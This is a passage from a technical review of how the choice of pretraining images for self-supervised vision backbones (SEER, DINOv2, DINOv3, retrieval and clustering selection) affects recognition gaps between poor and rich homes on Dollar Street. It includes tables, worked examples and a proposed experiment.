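The missing experiment would vary region and income separately while keeping the camera, the objects and the number of images the same. Europe is a poor choice for this because so few European homes are in the low-income bucket. Africa and Asia have homes at both ends of the scale. One workable design is:

1. Photograph about 2,500 low-income and 2,500 high-income homes on each continent, with the same phone, the same list of objects and about 100 pictures per home. This gives four sets of 250,000 photographs.
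2. Add each set to the same 5 million web images. Make a fifth mix by adding 250,000 more web images, so that every mix has the same size.
3. Pretrain the same self-supervised backbone on each mix, three times from different random starting points.
4. Freeze the backbones and test them on homes that supplied no training images, once with an ImageNet probe and once with a probe trained on local labels.
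5. Compare the hit rates for each combination of region and income.

If photographs from poor African homes raise the hit rate in poor Asian homes as much as in poor African ones, income and the objects that go with it matter more than location. If they help only in Africa, location matters apart from income. If all four sets help poor homes equally, the backbone just needed more pictures of household objects. If no set helps more than the extra web images do, the gap has another cause, or 250,000 photographs are too few. A second round with the four sets matched for visual variety would test whether variety explains any advantage.

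At GeoDE's price of $1.08 per image, a million photographs would cost about $1.1 million, and surveying household incomes would add to that. The test set would also have to be larger than Dollar Street. Under the assumptions used earlier, having 300 homes per group instead of 62 would narrow the interval for the difference between two backbones to about ± 0.8 to 1.3 points.

A cheaper version could use geotagged Flickr images, with equal numbers from each country. This would test whether the geography of pretraining images matters, but most of the images would show public scenes, and visitors would have taken many of them. Photographs from inside poor homes could still help even if this version brought no improvement on household objects.

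## Pretraining on unselected images instead of labelled ones

Self-supervised training needs no labels, so developers don't have to collect images that fit a list of English nouns. They can take photographs at random from a platform where people around the world post them, as researchers at Meta did with Instagram in the SEER project. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) presented the first SEER model, which has 1.3 billion weights. Its 2022 successor, SEERv2, has 10 billion. On Dollar Street, hit rates rose for every group of homes, and the gap between rich and poor homes narrowed by about a tenth. Most of the improvement seems to come from the absence of labels and the number of images. The evidence that Instagram's wider geography helped is weak.

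### Learning from a billion random posts

For SEERv2, Goyal and colleagues drew 1 billion public Instagram images at random. They left out images from the European Union, to comply with its data-protection law, and applied no other filter. They trained the network with SwAV, a method that sorts images into groups it learns along the way:

1. Make six altered crops of a photograph.
2. Compare the features of one crop with 16,000 prototypes, which are lists of numbers that the network learns along with its weights. This gives a probability p_k for each prototype k, higher for prototypes that the crop resembles more.
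3. Compute a target distribution q_k, called a code, from another crop of the same photograph. An adjustment spreads the photographs in each batch roughly evenly over the prototypes, so the network can't put them all in one group.
4. Change the weights to reduce −Σ q_k log p_k.

Suppose there are only three prototypes and the photograph shows a pot on a clay stove. The crop with the flames has the code (0.9, 0.1, 0.0). If the crop with the pot produces the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the loss is 2.23. The loss falls to 0.48 once training has moved these probabilities to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The network now gives flames and pots more similar features because they appeared in the same photograph.

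The full run took 126,000 steps with 7,936 images each, so the network saw each photograph once.

### Why wider coverage seemed likely

Meta AI's *SEER 10B* (2022) argues that labelled collections contain only a tiny fraction of the world's variety, and that training without them made it possible to use images far more geographically diverse than ImageNet's. The SEERv2 paper adds that self-supervised training tends to pick up whatever varies in its images, so photographs from around the world should teach a network how objects vary from place to place.

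Random images show some things much more often than others, and Goyal and colleagues also expected that a network that is too small might learn only the common ones. They cite the 2021 SEER work as evidence that even a model with a billion weights stopped improving after 32 million images, and they built the 10-billion-weight model partly to get past that limit.

Suppose that one Instagram image in 2 million shows a pot on three stones over a fire. A random sample of 1 million images would probably contain one such image or none, a sample of 32 million about 16, and a sample of 1 billion about 500. If SwAV spread the billion images evenly over 16,000 prototypes, each prototype would get about 62,500, so the 500 cooking fires would probably share one with campfires or barbecues.

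### Gains on Dollar Street

The fairest comparison in the SEERv2 paper is between two networks of the same design, each with 693 million weights, one trained with ImageNet's labels and the other on the billion Instagram images. Goyal and colleagues then fine-tuned both on the same ImageNet photographs. The table shows the Instagram-trained network's published relative gains in hit rate over the supervised network, and how far the share of missed photographs fell.

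| Homes | Relative gain, 693 million weights | Relative gain, 10 billion weights | Fall in misses, 693 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 23% | 24% | 22% |
| Medium income | 16% | 17% | 32% |
| High income | 10% | 11% | 37% |
| Africa | 21% | 22% | 26% |
| Asia | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| Americas | 13% | 15% | 30% |
| Europe | 11% | 12% | 35% |

The relative gains are largest for low-income homes and Africa, and smallest for high-income homes and Europe. The percentage falls in misses show the opposite pattern, because the same gain in points is a larger relative gain, but a smaller relative fall in misses, for a group that starts lower. The smaller SEER network narrowed the income gap from 29.6 points to 26.5. Under the earlier assumptions about how much homes differ, the margin on that 3.1-point change is about ± 1.9 if the two networks' results correlate at 0.9 across homes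 and ± 3.4 if they correlate at 0.7. The 11.2-point rise in the hit rate for poor homes is far larger than any such margin.

A network with over 14 times as many weights had almost the same hit rate for low-income homes (59.7%, up from 59.5%) and for Africa (65.9%, down from 66.0%). The hit rate rose by 1.6 points in the Americas and 1.0 in Europe, and both the income and regional gaps widened slightly. Goyal and colleagues' conclusion that fairness results improve with model size holds for their test on faces, where the difference between men and women in same-gender retrieval fell from 9 points to 2, but not for the gaps on Dollar Street. If limited capacity had kept the network from learning rare objects, the larger model should have gained most in the poorest homes.

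Goyal and colleagues hypothesize that the geographic diversity of the Instagram images explains the pattern of gains. But misses on European homes fell by 35%, more than on African ones, even though the training images excluded the European Union. Some European images must have remained, since Serbia and the United Kingdom are outside the Union, and the paper doesn't say whether the exclusion depended on the user's location or the photograph's. Even so, more local images can hardly be the main reason for the improvement in Europe.

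### Changing one thing at a time

In the SEERv2 comparison, the labels, the source of the images and their number all differ. *Fairness Indicators*, the paper that introduced the test protocol, includes a data ablation that separates these factors better. Goyal and colleagues took one network design with about 700 million weights and trained separate copies without labels on ImageNet and on 1 million, 32 million and 1 billion random Instagram images. They compared these networks with one trained on ImageNet's labels and one trained on hashtags.

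| Comparison | Intended change | Effect on hit rates | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels, then without | Labels | Higher for every group | Nothing in the images |
| ImageNet without labels, then 1 million Instagram images | Source | Lower | Training settings, and ImageNet has 28% more images |
| 1 million, 32 million, then 1 billion Instagram images | Number of images | Higher, with a large gain in the last step | Probably the amount of training |
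| 3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags, then 1 billion without | Hashtags and the filter for English nouns | Higher for every group | Training method and number of images |

The paper presents these results mostly in charts, with few exact figures. It reports a difference in hit rate of 0.25 between low-income and high-income homes, and about 0.20 between Africa and Europe, but doesn't link either figure to a specific model. All the networks it compares still had large gaps, including the one trained on a billion images.

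Each set-up had only one network, so small differences could be due to chance. The comparison of image sources is the least reliable, because SwAV's settings suited ImageNet, while the SEER team had tuned its settings for random images at a much larger scale. Using SEER's settings on only 1 million images may have put Instagram at a disadvantage.

### The effect of removing labels

Training without labels helped even when the images were the same. This is likely because training on labels doesn't reward a network for distinguishing two kinds of stove that share a label. The network may therefore learn to ignore the difference, which self-supervised training doesn't encourage.

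A test in the SEERv2 paper supports the same conclusion. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 4.2 million geotagged Flickr images, then tested how accurately they located 237 other photographs. The network pretrained on ImageNet's labels placed 60.3% of them within 750 km of the correct location. With self-supervised pretraining, networks of the same design placed 72.2% using ImageNet images and 73.4% using Instagram images. Meta AI presents this ability as evidence that SEER understands images from across the world, but the self-supervised ImageNet network located only three fewer photographs.

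The benefit of dropping labels does not appear on every test. On ObjectNet, which contains household objects in unusual positions, a self-supervised model trained on ImageNet scored 44.7% and a supervised one scored 44.1%.

### The effect of source and scale

With about a million pretraining images, ImageNet was a better source than Instagram. This may be partly because ImageNet images mostly show single objects, as many Dollar Street photographs do, whereas a random Instagram image often shows a person. The classifiers also learned their labels from ImageNet photographs, which may favour a backbone that has already seen similar ones. Goyal and colleagues accept that ImageNet is not a worse source than Instagram for this task. The result is evidence against the idea that random images are better in themselves, but it doesn't show which source would be better at a billion images, since ImageNet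 is far smaller than that.

Scale made the clearest difference. The gain between 32 million and 1 billion images was large, even though the 2021 SEER results had levelled off by then and the retrieval of same-gender faces hardly improved beyond 32 million images. Faces are common on Instagram, while wood fires and chewing sticks are presumably rare, so accuracy on a benchmark of common subjects can stop improving long before a backbone has seen enough of the rare ones. A developer who stops adding data when accuracy on a standard benchmark flattens could therefore stop too early for the backbone to do well on images from poor homes.

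The ObjectNet results suggest that adding images also helps when they are not random. Self-supervised training on the larger ImageNet-22K raised the score from 44.7% to 50.0%, and a billion Instagram images raised it to 54.3%. Larger networks also help, but only with enough data. On Dollar Street, larger networks trained on about a million images did hardly better than a small one with 25 million weights, but with a billion images, the 700-million-weight network was clearly better for every group.

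None of these experiments separates the effect of scale from that of geography. A billion random posts contain about a thousand times as many African photographs as a million do, but also about a thousand times as many American ones. The SEER researchers did not train a model on a billion American images to see whether it would work equally well.

Selecting training images may hurt performance. The network trained on hashtags used 3.6 times as many Instagram images as the one trained on unselected images, but had a lower hit rate for every group. The filter for English nouns may have removed unfamiliar objects of the kind that Dollar Street tests. But the hashtag network was also trained to predict hashtags, and that alone could explain its lower hit rate.

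### What happens when the backbone stays frozen

These Dollar Street results all come from fine-tuned networks. The SEERv2 paper tests frozen features with linear probes, but on other datasets. The table compares three networks of the same design and the 10-billion-weight SEERv2.

| Pretraining | ImageNet objects | Places205 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet without labels | 78.4% | 60.1% |
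| Instagram, 693 million weights | 76.0% | 61.9% |
| Instagram, 10 billion weights | 79.8% | 62.9% |

With frozen features, Instagram pretraining was worse than ImageNet pretraining for recognising ImageNet objects but better for recognising scenes. On 17 of 25 datasets, the smaller Instagram network beat self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks have an advantage on the ImageNet test because they trained on images from the same collection.

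Dollar Street shows everyday objects in cluttered rooms, so it falls between these two kinds of test. A developer who trains only a probe on ImageNet photographs may therefore see smaller or larger gains than those published. Meta released SEERv2's weights, so anyone with the hardware can test this.

### Who posts on Instagram

A random sample of Instagram images covers only people who have a phone, an internet connection and an account, and who choose to share pictures publicly. Families as poor as those in Dollar Street's low-income bucket are probably much rarer among these people than in the world's population. The SEER data have no income labels, so nobody knows how rare these families are.

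Goyal and colleagues found images from 192 countries in a sample of 10 million of their images, but this is weak evidence of geographic balance. A country that supplied only one image in a million would contribute about ten images to such a sample, so it would almost certainly appear.

In a second measurement, the researchers assigned each of the 30,000 most frequent hashtags from about 6 million images to the country that supplied most of its images. The United States received 14,962 hashtags, and about 90 other countries received the rest. The paper reports that more than half of the data is associated with other countries, but this is based on a count of hashtags rather than images. The count also ignores each hashtag's use outside its assigned country, so the share of American images could be quite different from one half.

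People also choose what to photograph, so a random sample of posts can include many countries and still contain few ordinary household objects from any of them. The hashtags form clusters around subjects such as food, sports, animals and weddings. Photographs tagged "shaadi" (an Indian wedding), "nikah" and "bridesmaid" received similar features, although the network was trained without the hashtags. This is encouraging for weddings, which people everywhere like to photograph, but it is little evidence of how well the network handles toilet paper, dish racks or roofs, which people seldom post.

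Meta AI tried to infer from SEERv2's behaviour whether a given image had been in its training data, and was right 50.02% of the time, no better than chance. This is good for the privacy of Instagram's users, but it means an auditor can't use the same method to check whether Dollar Street photographs were among the model's billion training images.

### Self-supervised training since 2022

Later work has shown that self-supervised training on web images scales well, but has mostly not examined geography. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained networks of 1 to 7 billion weights on 2 billion web images without captions. The images came from MetaCLIP, a collection selected for training image–text models, so they were not a random sample.

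Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP models on the same images with their captions, so the two kinds of training can be compared without the difference in data that confuses most comparisons. The self-supervised models kept improving at answering questions about images as they grew, while CLIP levelled off at about 3 billion weights. Models trained only on ImageNet did worse, and making them larger did not help. This agrees with the SEER results on the value of large and varied data.

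Their main tests were question answering, ImageNet classification, segmentation and depth estimation, none of which separates results by income or region. Image–text research has focused more on these differences. For example, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy on Dollar Street. The DINOv3 paper also reports results by income and region, but the model's training images were selected automatically.

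No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a self-supervised backbone on unselected web images and then measured the income or regional gap, so the 2022 SEER experiments are still the main evidence. Fan and colleagues' design would suit the question well. They trained self-supervised and CLIP models on the same images, so if the frozen models were tested on Dollar Street, any difference in the gap would have to come from the training method.

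## Selecting pretraining images by retrieval and clustering

Random web images show websites and dogs far more often than sink plungers, so a backbone trained on them learns mostly about common things. Since 2023, Meta has therefore trained its DINO backbones on images that software selects from a much larger pool. Retrieval-based selection starts with a trusted collection, called the seed set, and keeps the pool images that look most like it. Clustering-based selection groups the pool by visual similarity and samples evenly across the groups. Neither method needs captions or labels for the pool.

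Of the three main papers on these methods, only one tests the effect of selection on Dollar Street. Compared with training on the whole pool, clustering raised the hit rate for low-income homes by 1.3 points and retrieval lowered it by 0.8 points. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### How Meta built LVD-142M

DINOv2 learned from LVD-142M, a collection of 142 million images. Oquab and colleagues assembled it in six steps:

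1. They took image links from a public archive of crawled web pages, dropped links to unsafe or restricted sites, removed identical copies and pornographic images, and blurred identifiable faces. About 1.2 billion images remained.
2. They ran a copy-detection network over the pool and kept one image from each group of near-duplicates, which left 1.1 billion. They then deleted every group that resembled a picture in one of their evaluation datasets, which left 744 million.
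3. They computed features for the pool and the seed images with a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet-22K. Features used to compare images in this way are known as embeddings.
4. For seed sets with more than a million images, they retrieved the pool images with the highest cosine similarity to each seed image. They took four neighbours for every image in ImageNet-22K and in Google Landmarks, a collection of photographs of famous places. For every image in the standard ImageNet, they took 32.
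5. For smaller seed sets, they divided the pool into 100,000 clusters and found the clusters that matched more than three seed images. They drew 10,000 images from each of those clusters and kept at most a million per seed set.
6. They added ImageNet-22K, Google Landmarks and a collection of street photographs unchanged.

The selection took less than two days on 160 GPUs. Dollar Street is on the list of evaluation datasets, so the second step should have removed copies of its photographs from the pool. Leaked test images are therefore unlikely to explain DINOv2's hit rates.

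The published image counts show how much of the result depends on ImageNet:

| Source | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22K itself | 14.2 million | 10.0% |
| Neighbours of ImageNet-22K images | 56.8 million | 40.0% |
| Neighbours of standard ImageNet images | 41.0 million | 28.8% |
| Google Landmarks and its neighbours | 7.9 million | 5.6% |
| Street photographs | 1.4 million | 1.0% |
| Clusters matched to 21 smaller seed sets | 20.8 million | 14.6% |

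About 79% of LVD-142M is ImageNet or web images that resemble it. The smaller seed sets cover subjects such as flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, food, textures, artworks and indoor scenes, and none was collected to show objects in poor homes.

LVD-142M may be less skewed toward American images than ImageNet, because retrieval could match a photo of an American kettle with one of a kettle in Nairobi. The published breakdown lists seed sets but not countries, so the geography of the retrieved images is unknown.

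### A made-up pool of stoves

The seed images affect the mix of images retrieved. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 cooking photographs, 950 of modern stoves and 50 of open fires. A developer retrieves four neighbours for each of 100 seed images, using embeddings that separate stoves from fires well.

If all 100 seeds show modern stoves, the selection contains 400 modern stoves and no open fires, even though fires make up 5% of the pool and nobody decided to exclude them. If ten of the seeds show open fires, those ten bring in up to 40 fires and the other 90 bring in up to 360 stoves. Fires then make up 10% of the selection, twice their share of the pool.

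The selection therefore follows the mix of seeds much more closely than the mix of the pool. The link is weaker when several seeds retrieve the same image. If each fire seed picked four of the 50 fires at random, the ten seeds would find about 28 different fires between them. The 90 stove seeds would find about 300 different stoves, so fires would make up about 9% of the selection, compared with 10% of the seeds. Oquab and colleagues chose four neighbours per seed because larger numbers gave more repeats, even though the retrieved images still looked like good matches.

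Retrieval is also limited by what is in the pool: it can raise the share of images that show a rare object, but it can't supply photographs that nobody has put on the web. A developer who used 100 fire seeds could still find only the 50 fires in the pool, and any further neighbours would be modern stoves.

### Balancing the pool without seeds

Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, tried to select pretraining images without seeds. They wanted a large, diverse and balanced set, where balanced means that each visual concept has roughly the same number of images. To test whether balance matters, they resampled ImageNet so that a few classes had most of the images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.7% with the original set to 79.0%, 74.2% and 57.0% as they increased the imbalance.

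The obvious way to balance an unlabelled pool is to run k-means, a standard clustering method, and take the same number of images from every cluster. K-means chooses cluster centres that minimise

Σ |x − c(x)|²

where x is an image's embedding, c(x) is the nearest centre and the sum runs over all images. This total grows with the number of images, so a common subject gets many clusters. When Vo and colleagues divided their pool into 10,000 clusters, 300 of them showed websites.

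K-means clustering puts rare subjects at a disadvantage, as a small example from the paper shows. Suppose 5,000 points lie on a line between 0.9 and 1.1, with two more points at 2 and two at 3, and k-means has to form three clusters. A person would choose centres at 1, 2 and 3, which gives a total squared distance of 16.7. K-means gets a lower total by splitting the 5,000 points into two clusters and merging the other four into one centred at 2.5. (The paper gives this total as 6.0, but it should be about 5.2.) In a pool of images of modern stoves, an image of an open fire is like one of those four points.

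The remedy is to run k-means again on the cluster centres, and then again on the new centres. With many clusters, the density of the centres is proportional to

p^(d/(d+2))

where p is the density of images and d is the number of dimensions. An exponent of 1 would reproduce the imbalance of the pool, and an exponent of 0 would spread the centres evenly. Each further round multiplies the exponent by d/(d+2), so it moves towards 0.

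How quickly it does so depends on d. After 30 rounds, the exponent would still be 0.94 with d = 1,024, the number of values in each embedding. But images probably vary in far fewer independent ways, and with d = 20 the exponent would fall to about 0.06. The formula alone can't show how balanced the result is, so the evidence comes from training. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with many rare species, accuracy was 65.9% with the unselected pool, 70.1% with ordinary k-means and 75.7% with four levels of clustering.

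The full procedure, called hierarchical k-means with balanced sampling, works as follows:

1. Group 743 million web images into 10 million clusters, with about 74 images in each.
2. Group the centres of those clusters into 500,000 larger clusters, then 50,000, then 10,000. At each of these three levels, repeat the clustering ten times on a small, even sample of the points, which spreads the centres further.
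3. Choose a total, here 100 million images. Find the number n for which taking n images from every top-level cluster, or all its images if it has fewer than n, adds up to that total.
4. Apply the same rule to the smaller clusters inside each large one, down to the lowest level, and then pick images at random.

### When clustering helps open fires

The invented pool of 950 stoves and 50 fires shows when this procedure helps. Suppose the pool splits into eight clusters, seven of modern stoves and one of open fires, and the developer wants 400 images. Taking n = 50 from each cluster keeps all 50 fires, which make up 12.5% of the selection, compared with 5% of the pool.

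Now suppose the fires share a cluster with 100 gas stoves whose flames are visible. The developer again takes 50 images from each of the eight clusters. A third of the images in the mixed cluster are fires, so the developer selects about 17 fires. They make up 4% of the selection, slightly less than their share of the pool. If a lower level of the hierarchy separates fires from gas flames, the developer takes 25 of each, and fires make up 6% of the selection.

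| Selection from the invented pool | Modern stoves | Open fires | Share of fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Retrieval, 100 stove seeds | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Retrieval, 90 stove seeds and 10 fire seeds | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| Clustering, fires have their own cluster | 350 | 50 | 12.5% |
| Clustering, fires share a cluster with gas flames | 383 | 17 | 4% |
| Clustering, a lower level separates the two | 375 | 25 | 6% |

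At real scale, very rare objects are likely to share a cluster with other things. If one image in 2 million shows a pot on three stones over a fire, the pool of 743 million has about 370 of them. A top-level cluster holds about 74,000 images on average, so these would almost certainly be grouped with other images, and separating them would depend on the lower levels. In a typical branch of the hierarchy, balanced sampling keeps about 13% of the images, which would be about 50 of the 370. A random sample of 100 million images would contain the same number. Balanced sampling would keep more of them than random sampling only if they fell in a thinly populated branch.

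Balancing can also remove useful images because they are common. Nine of the 50 largest clusters in the pool showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings, and together held more than 35 million images, or 5% of the pool. About 600,000 remained after selection, or 0.6% of the selected set. Vo and colleagues think this explains why training on the unselected pool gave slightly better results at estimating depth and labelling each part of a scene. Selection may have discarded household photographs from poor homes, although the lower levels of clustering would protect them if they looked different enough from hotel rooms and property listings.

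### DINOv3's mixture

In August 2025, Siméoni and colleagues combined retrieval and clustering for DINOv3. Their pool was about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, and they drew the training data from three sources.

The largest of the three sources is a set of 1.689 billion images chosen by hierarchical k-means on DINOv2 embeddings, with five levels ranging from 200 million clusters to 25,000. The second is a set of images retrieved from the pool because they resemble selected seed datasets, much as in LVD-142M. The third consists of public datasets used whole, including both versions of ImageNet and the street photographs from LVD-142M.

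The training schedule gave ImageNet much more weight than its share of the dataset. In 10% of the training steps, the network received only images from the standard ImageNet. Training ran for a million steps of 4,096 images each, so each ImageNet image appeared about 320 times. The other sources shared the remaining steps, so an image from the large clustered set appeared at most about twice.

This may be a sensible choice for a general-purpose backbone. For household objects, it has a drawback that doesn't appear in the published results, because the network saw ImageNet's stoves and kitchens most often.

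### What the data ablations tested

Each paper includes a data ablation, an experiment that changes the training images but keeps the network and training length the same. None of the three uses GeoDE, and only one uses Dollar Street.

| Paper | Training sets compared | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oquab and colleagues | ImageNet-22K, ImageNet-22K without the standard ImageNet classes, random web images, LVD-142M | No | No |
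| Vo and colleagues | ImageNet, ImageNet-22K, neighbours of ImageNet, whole web pool, clustered selection | Yes | No |
| Siméoni and colleagues | Instagram pool, clustered selection, retrieved selection, mixture | No | No |

In the DINOv2 ablation, a model pretrained on LVD-142M beat one pretrained on 142 million random images from the same web source on most tests. It led by 14.3 points on iNaturalist, which was not a seed set, by 2.5 points on ImageNet, and by 0.4 points on Places205, a test of scene recognition. The model pretrained on random images did better on a test of labeling each part of a scene, 48.5 to 47.7. Selection clearly helped with species and fine distinctions but made little difference to scenes, which are closer to what Dollar Street shows.

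The nearest substitute for Dollar Street in the DINOv3 ablation is ObjectNet, a household-object test. The network trained on the Instagram pool scored 70.3%, compared with 70.7% for retrieval, 72.3% for clustering and 72.8% for the mixture. Vo and colleagues measured ObjectNet accuracy of 67.1% for the whole pool, 65.1% for retrieval and 69.3% for clustering. Clustering therefore helped with household objects in both papers, while retrieval made little difference in the DINOv3 ablation and lowered accuracy in the experiments of Vo and colleagues. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, however, retrieval clearly beat clustering in the DINOv3 ablation.

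### The one test on Dollar Street

Vo and colleagues trained a network the size of DINOv2's largest on each of five image sets and tested it with the Goyal protocol. They state that they did not fine-tune the network, so their results are for frozen features. Because they followed the DINOv2 evaluation, which several of them had worked on, the DINOv2 results on Dollar Street are somewhat more likely to come from frozen features too.

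| Training images | Number | Low income | High income | Income gap in points | Income error ratio | Africa | Europe | Regional gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 48.6 | 79.1 | 30.5 | 2.5 | 55.4 | 80.0 | 24.6 |
| ImageNet-22K | 14 million | 65.1 | 89.4 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 72.1 | 89.2 | 17.1 |
| Neighbours of ImageNet | 100 million | 64.6 | 89.5 | 24.9 | 3.4 | 71.2 | 89.4 | 18.2 |
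| Whole web pool | 743 million | 65.4 | 89.8 | 24.4 | 3.4 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 17.5 |
| Clustered selection | 100 million | 66.7 | 89.7 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 72.7 | 89.0 | 16.3 |

By far the largest difference is between standard ImageNet and the four larger sets, each of which raised the hit rate for low-income homes by at least 16 points. ImageNet-22K did about as well as a web pool with 50 times as many images, probably because its many more categories supply much of the variety that standard ImageNet lacks.

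Among the larger sets, clustering gave the best hit rate for low-income homes and the smallest income and regional gaps. The income gap narrowed by 1.4 points compared with the whole pool, almost entirely because the hit rate for low-income homes rose. The regional gap narrowed by 1.2 points, but two thirds of that came from a lower hit rate in Europe.

These differences are hard to distinguish from noise. Clustering's 1.3-point gain over the whole pool is smaller than both margins estimated earlier for two networks on low-income homes, ± 1.7 and ± 2.9 points. Networks that differ only in their training images may agree more closely than those estimates assume. If their results correlate at 0.95 across homes, the margin would be ± 1.2 points, just below the gain. Each image set also had only one training run, which adds to the uncertainty.

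Retrieval did slightly worse than the whole pool for every income and regional group. Its hit rate for low-income homes was 2.1 points below that of clustering, which exceeds the narrower of the two margins but not the wider one. This is weak evidence against retrieval from ImageNet seeds. It is even weaker evidence about LVD-142M, because the retrieved set here used only the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet as seeds, with about 78 neighbours each, while LVD-142M drew on more than 20 seed sets.

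The networks trained for the same number of steps on every set, so they saw each image more often when the set was smaller. With DINOv2's usual batch of 3,072 images, they saw each image in the whole pool fewer than three times and each image in either selected set about 19 times. The experiment therefore compares the sets at a fixed amount of computation. A longer run might favour the whole pool, because the networks would have more left to learn from it.

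### Why SEERv2 and DINOv2 don't settle the matter

DINOv2 has a higher hit rate than SEERv2 for low-income homes and a smaller income gap. Oquab and colleagues compare the two backbones directly and describe SEERv2's Instagram images as geographically diverse. Their comparison doesn't show whether retrieval caused these results, because the backbones also differ in design, training method and perhaps fine-tuning.

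Vo and colleagues trained a network on the whole web pool, filtering the images only for safety, size and duplicates. Its design and training method are almost the same as DINOv2's, which makes it a useful intermediate point of comparison.

| Backbone | Training images | Low income | High income | Income gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | Random Instagram images | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 |
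| Network trained by Vo and colleagues | Whole web pool | 65.4 | 89.8 | 24.4 |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 |

About three quarters of DINOv2's gain over SEERv2 for low-income homes, and two thirds of the narrowing of the gap, appear without retrieval. The rest could come from LVD-142M, from DINOv2's final training phase on larger images, or from chance. The first two rows differ in design, training method and image source, so the table doesn't show which of these mattered.

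DINOv3 can't settle the question either, because it has about six times as many weights as DINOv2, a pool from Instagram instead of the wider web and a changed training method. Siméoni and colleagues have already trained the four networks for their ablation. Running them on Dollar Street would take little computing and would show whether clustering's small advantage for poor homes appears again in a pool 20 times larger.

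### The embedding network has biases too

Both methods use a network to measure how similar images are. The network used for LVD-142M was trained on ImageNet-22K. Vo and colleagues used one trained on the standard ImageNet, and DINOv3's developers used DINOv2, which was trained on images chosen for their similarity to ImageNet. A weakness in the first network could therefore carry over to later training data, although nobody has measured whether this happens.

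Retrieval can return the wrong images even from good seeds if the embedding misses a feature that distinguishes the seeds from other images. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one high for bright metal and one high for flames. A cooking fire and a birthday candle both get (0.1, 0.9), so their cosine similarity is 1. If the pool contains a thousand candles for every cooking fire, the four nearest neighbours of a cooking-fire seed will almost certainly be candles. A third number that is high for pots would separate them. The fire would become (0.1, 0.9, 0.9) and the candle (0.1, 0.9, 0.0), which lowers their similarity to 0.71. Another cooking fire at (0.2, 0.8, 0.9) would have a similarity of 0.99 to the seed.

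Vo and colleagues tested how much the embeddings matter by repeating their clustering with embeddings from three networks. They then trained a backbone of about 300 million weights on each selection of images.

| Network that supplied the embeddings | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, whole pool | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Trained on the whole web pool | 39.6% | 63.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 66.4% | 75.7% |
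| Trained on ImageNet-22K | 69.1% | 76.5% |

ImageNet-A contains photographs that older classifiers get wrong. Balanced selection using embeddings learned from the raw pool gave worse results on both tests than no selection. It helped only when the embeddings came from a hand-assembled collection. Clustering needs no seed images, but in this experiment it still depended on ImageNet.

One interpretation is that training on ImageNet leads a network to group images by object, which makes the clusters meaningful. Another is that these embeddings favour variety among the kinds of object in ImageNet, which raises scores on the tests. Both may be true. The ablation did not include Dollar Street, so it doesn't show whether the choice of embeddings changes results on images from poor homes.

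A developer can check for this problem before any training by collecting 100 photographs of objects from poor homes, retrieving the ten nearest pool images for each, and having people count how many show the same kind of object. A low count means that either the embeddings represent these objects badly or the pool has few such images. To find out which, the developer can add other photographs of the same objects to the pool and repeat the search. If the added photographs rank first, the embeddings are good enough and the pool has too few such images.

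### The case for and against retrieval

The best argument for retrieval is the control it gives developers. A developer who knows what the backbone will be used for can choose seed images to suit that use, and a small seed set is enough. LVD-142M used 1,020 photographs of flowers to retrieve a million web images. Photographs of stoves, washing places and toothbrushes from poor homes could have been given the same share. At GeoDE's price per photograph, 1,020 of them would cost about $1,100, though reaching poor families would probably cost more. Retrieval also works on images without captions, which matters because selection using text can exclude pictures described in other languages.

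Selecting images this way is also more efficient. LVD-142M is about a fifth the size of the pool it came from, and on most tests a network trained on it did better than one trained on random images for the same number of steps.

The main argument against retrieval is that the control it offers depends on the developer's foresight. Objects missing from the seeds tend to be missing from the selection too, as the open fires were in the invented example, and a developer who has never seen a charcoal stove won't think to include one. Most of the seeds in LVD-142M came from existing benchmarks. Several of these benchmarks were also used to evaluate DINOv2, so its good scores on them partly reflect the choice of seeds. Dollar Street was not a seed set, and the one published comparison on it shows no advantage for retrieval.

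GeoDE's photographs are balanced by region, which makes them a plausible seed set, but they probably include few very poor homes. GeoDE's definition of a stove leaves out wood fires, so its stove photographs would retrieve few images of them. A developer who used GeoDE as a seed set could also no longer use it as a test set. New photographs from poor homes would be better seeds, with Dollar Street kept for testing and copies of its photographs removed from the pool.

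With clustering, a developer doesn't need to know in advance which images to look for, but she also can't deliberately favour poor homes. Clustering balances the pool by appearance, so a cluster of steel sinks counts for as much as a cluster of outdoor washing places. The DINOv3 mixture suggests that the two methods can be combined. To improve results on poor homes, a developer could take most images from a clustered selection and add retrieved images of the objects that the backbone misses in her own tests. No published experiment has tried this.

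### A 2026 result from satellite images

Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested how far selection can shrink a pool full of near-identical images. Their method, GeoSelect, keeps 1% of an archive of 2.2 million satellite scenes covering the Earth's land and coasts.

GeoSelect scores each scene in two ways. It divides the scene into patches, computes features for each patch with an existing satellite backbone and measures how much they vary:

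L = ½ Σ log(1 + σ_d² / ε_d²)

Here σ_d² is the variance of feature d across the patches, ε_d is the typical standard deviation of that feature within a scene, and the sum runs over the features. Bare desert scores low and a varied landscape scores high, as with the entropy that Kaur and colleagues calculated for satellite images. The other score measures how different a scene is from the more varied scenes in its cluster, so a near-copy scores lower than a more varied version of the same landscape. GeoSelect takes more scenes from clusters with many distinct scenes, choosing those with the highest combined scores.

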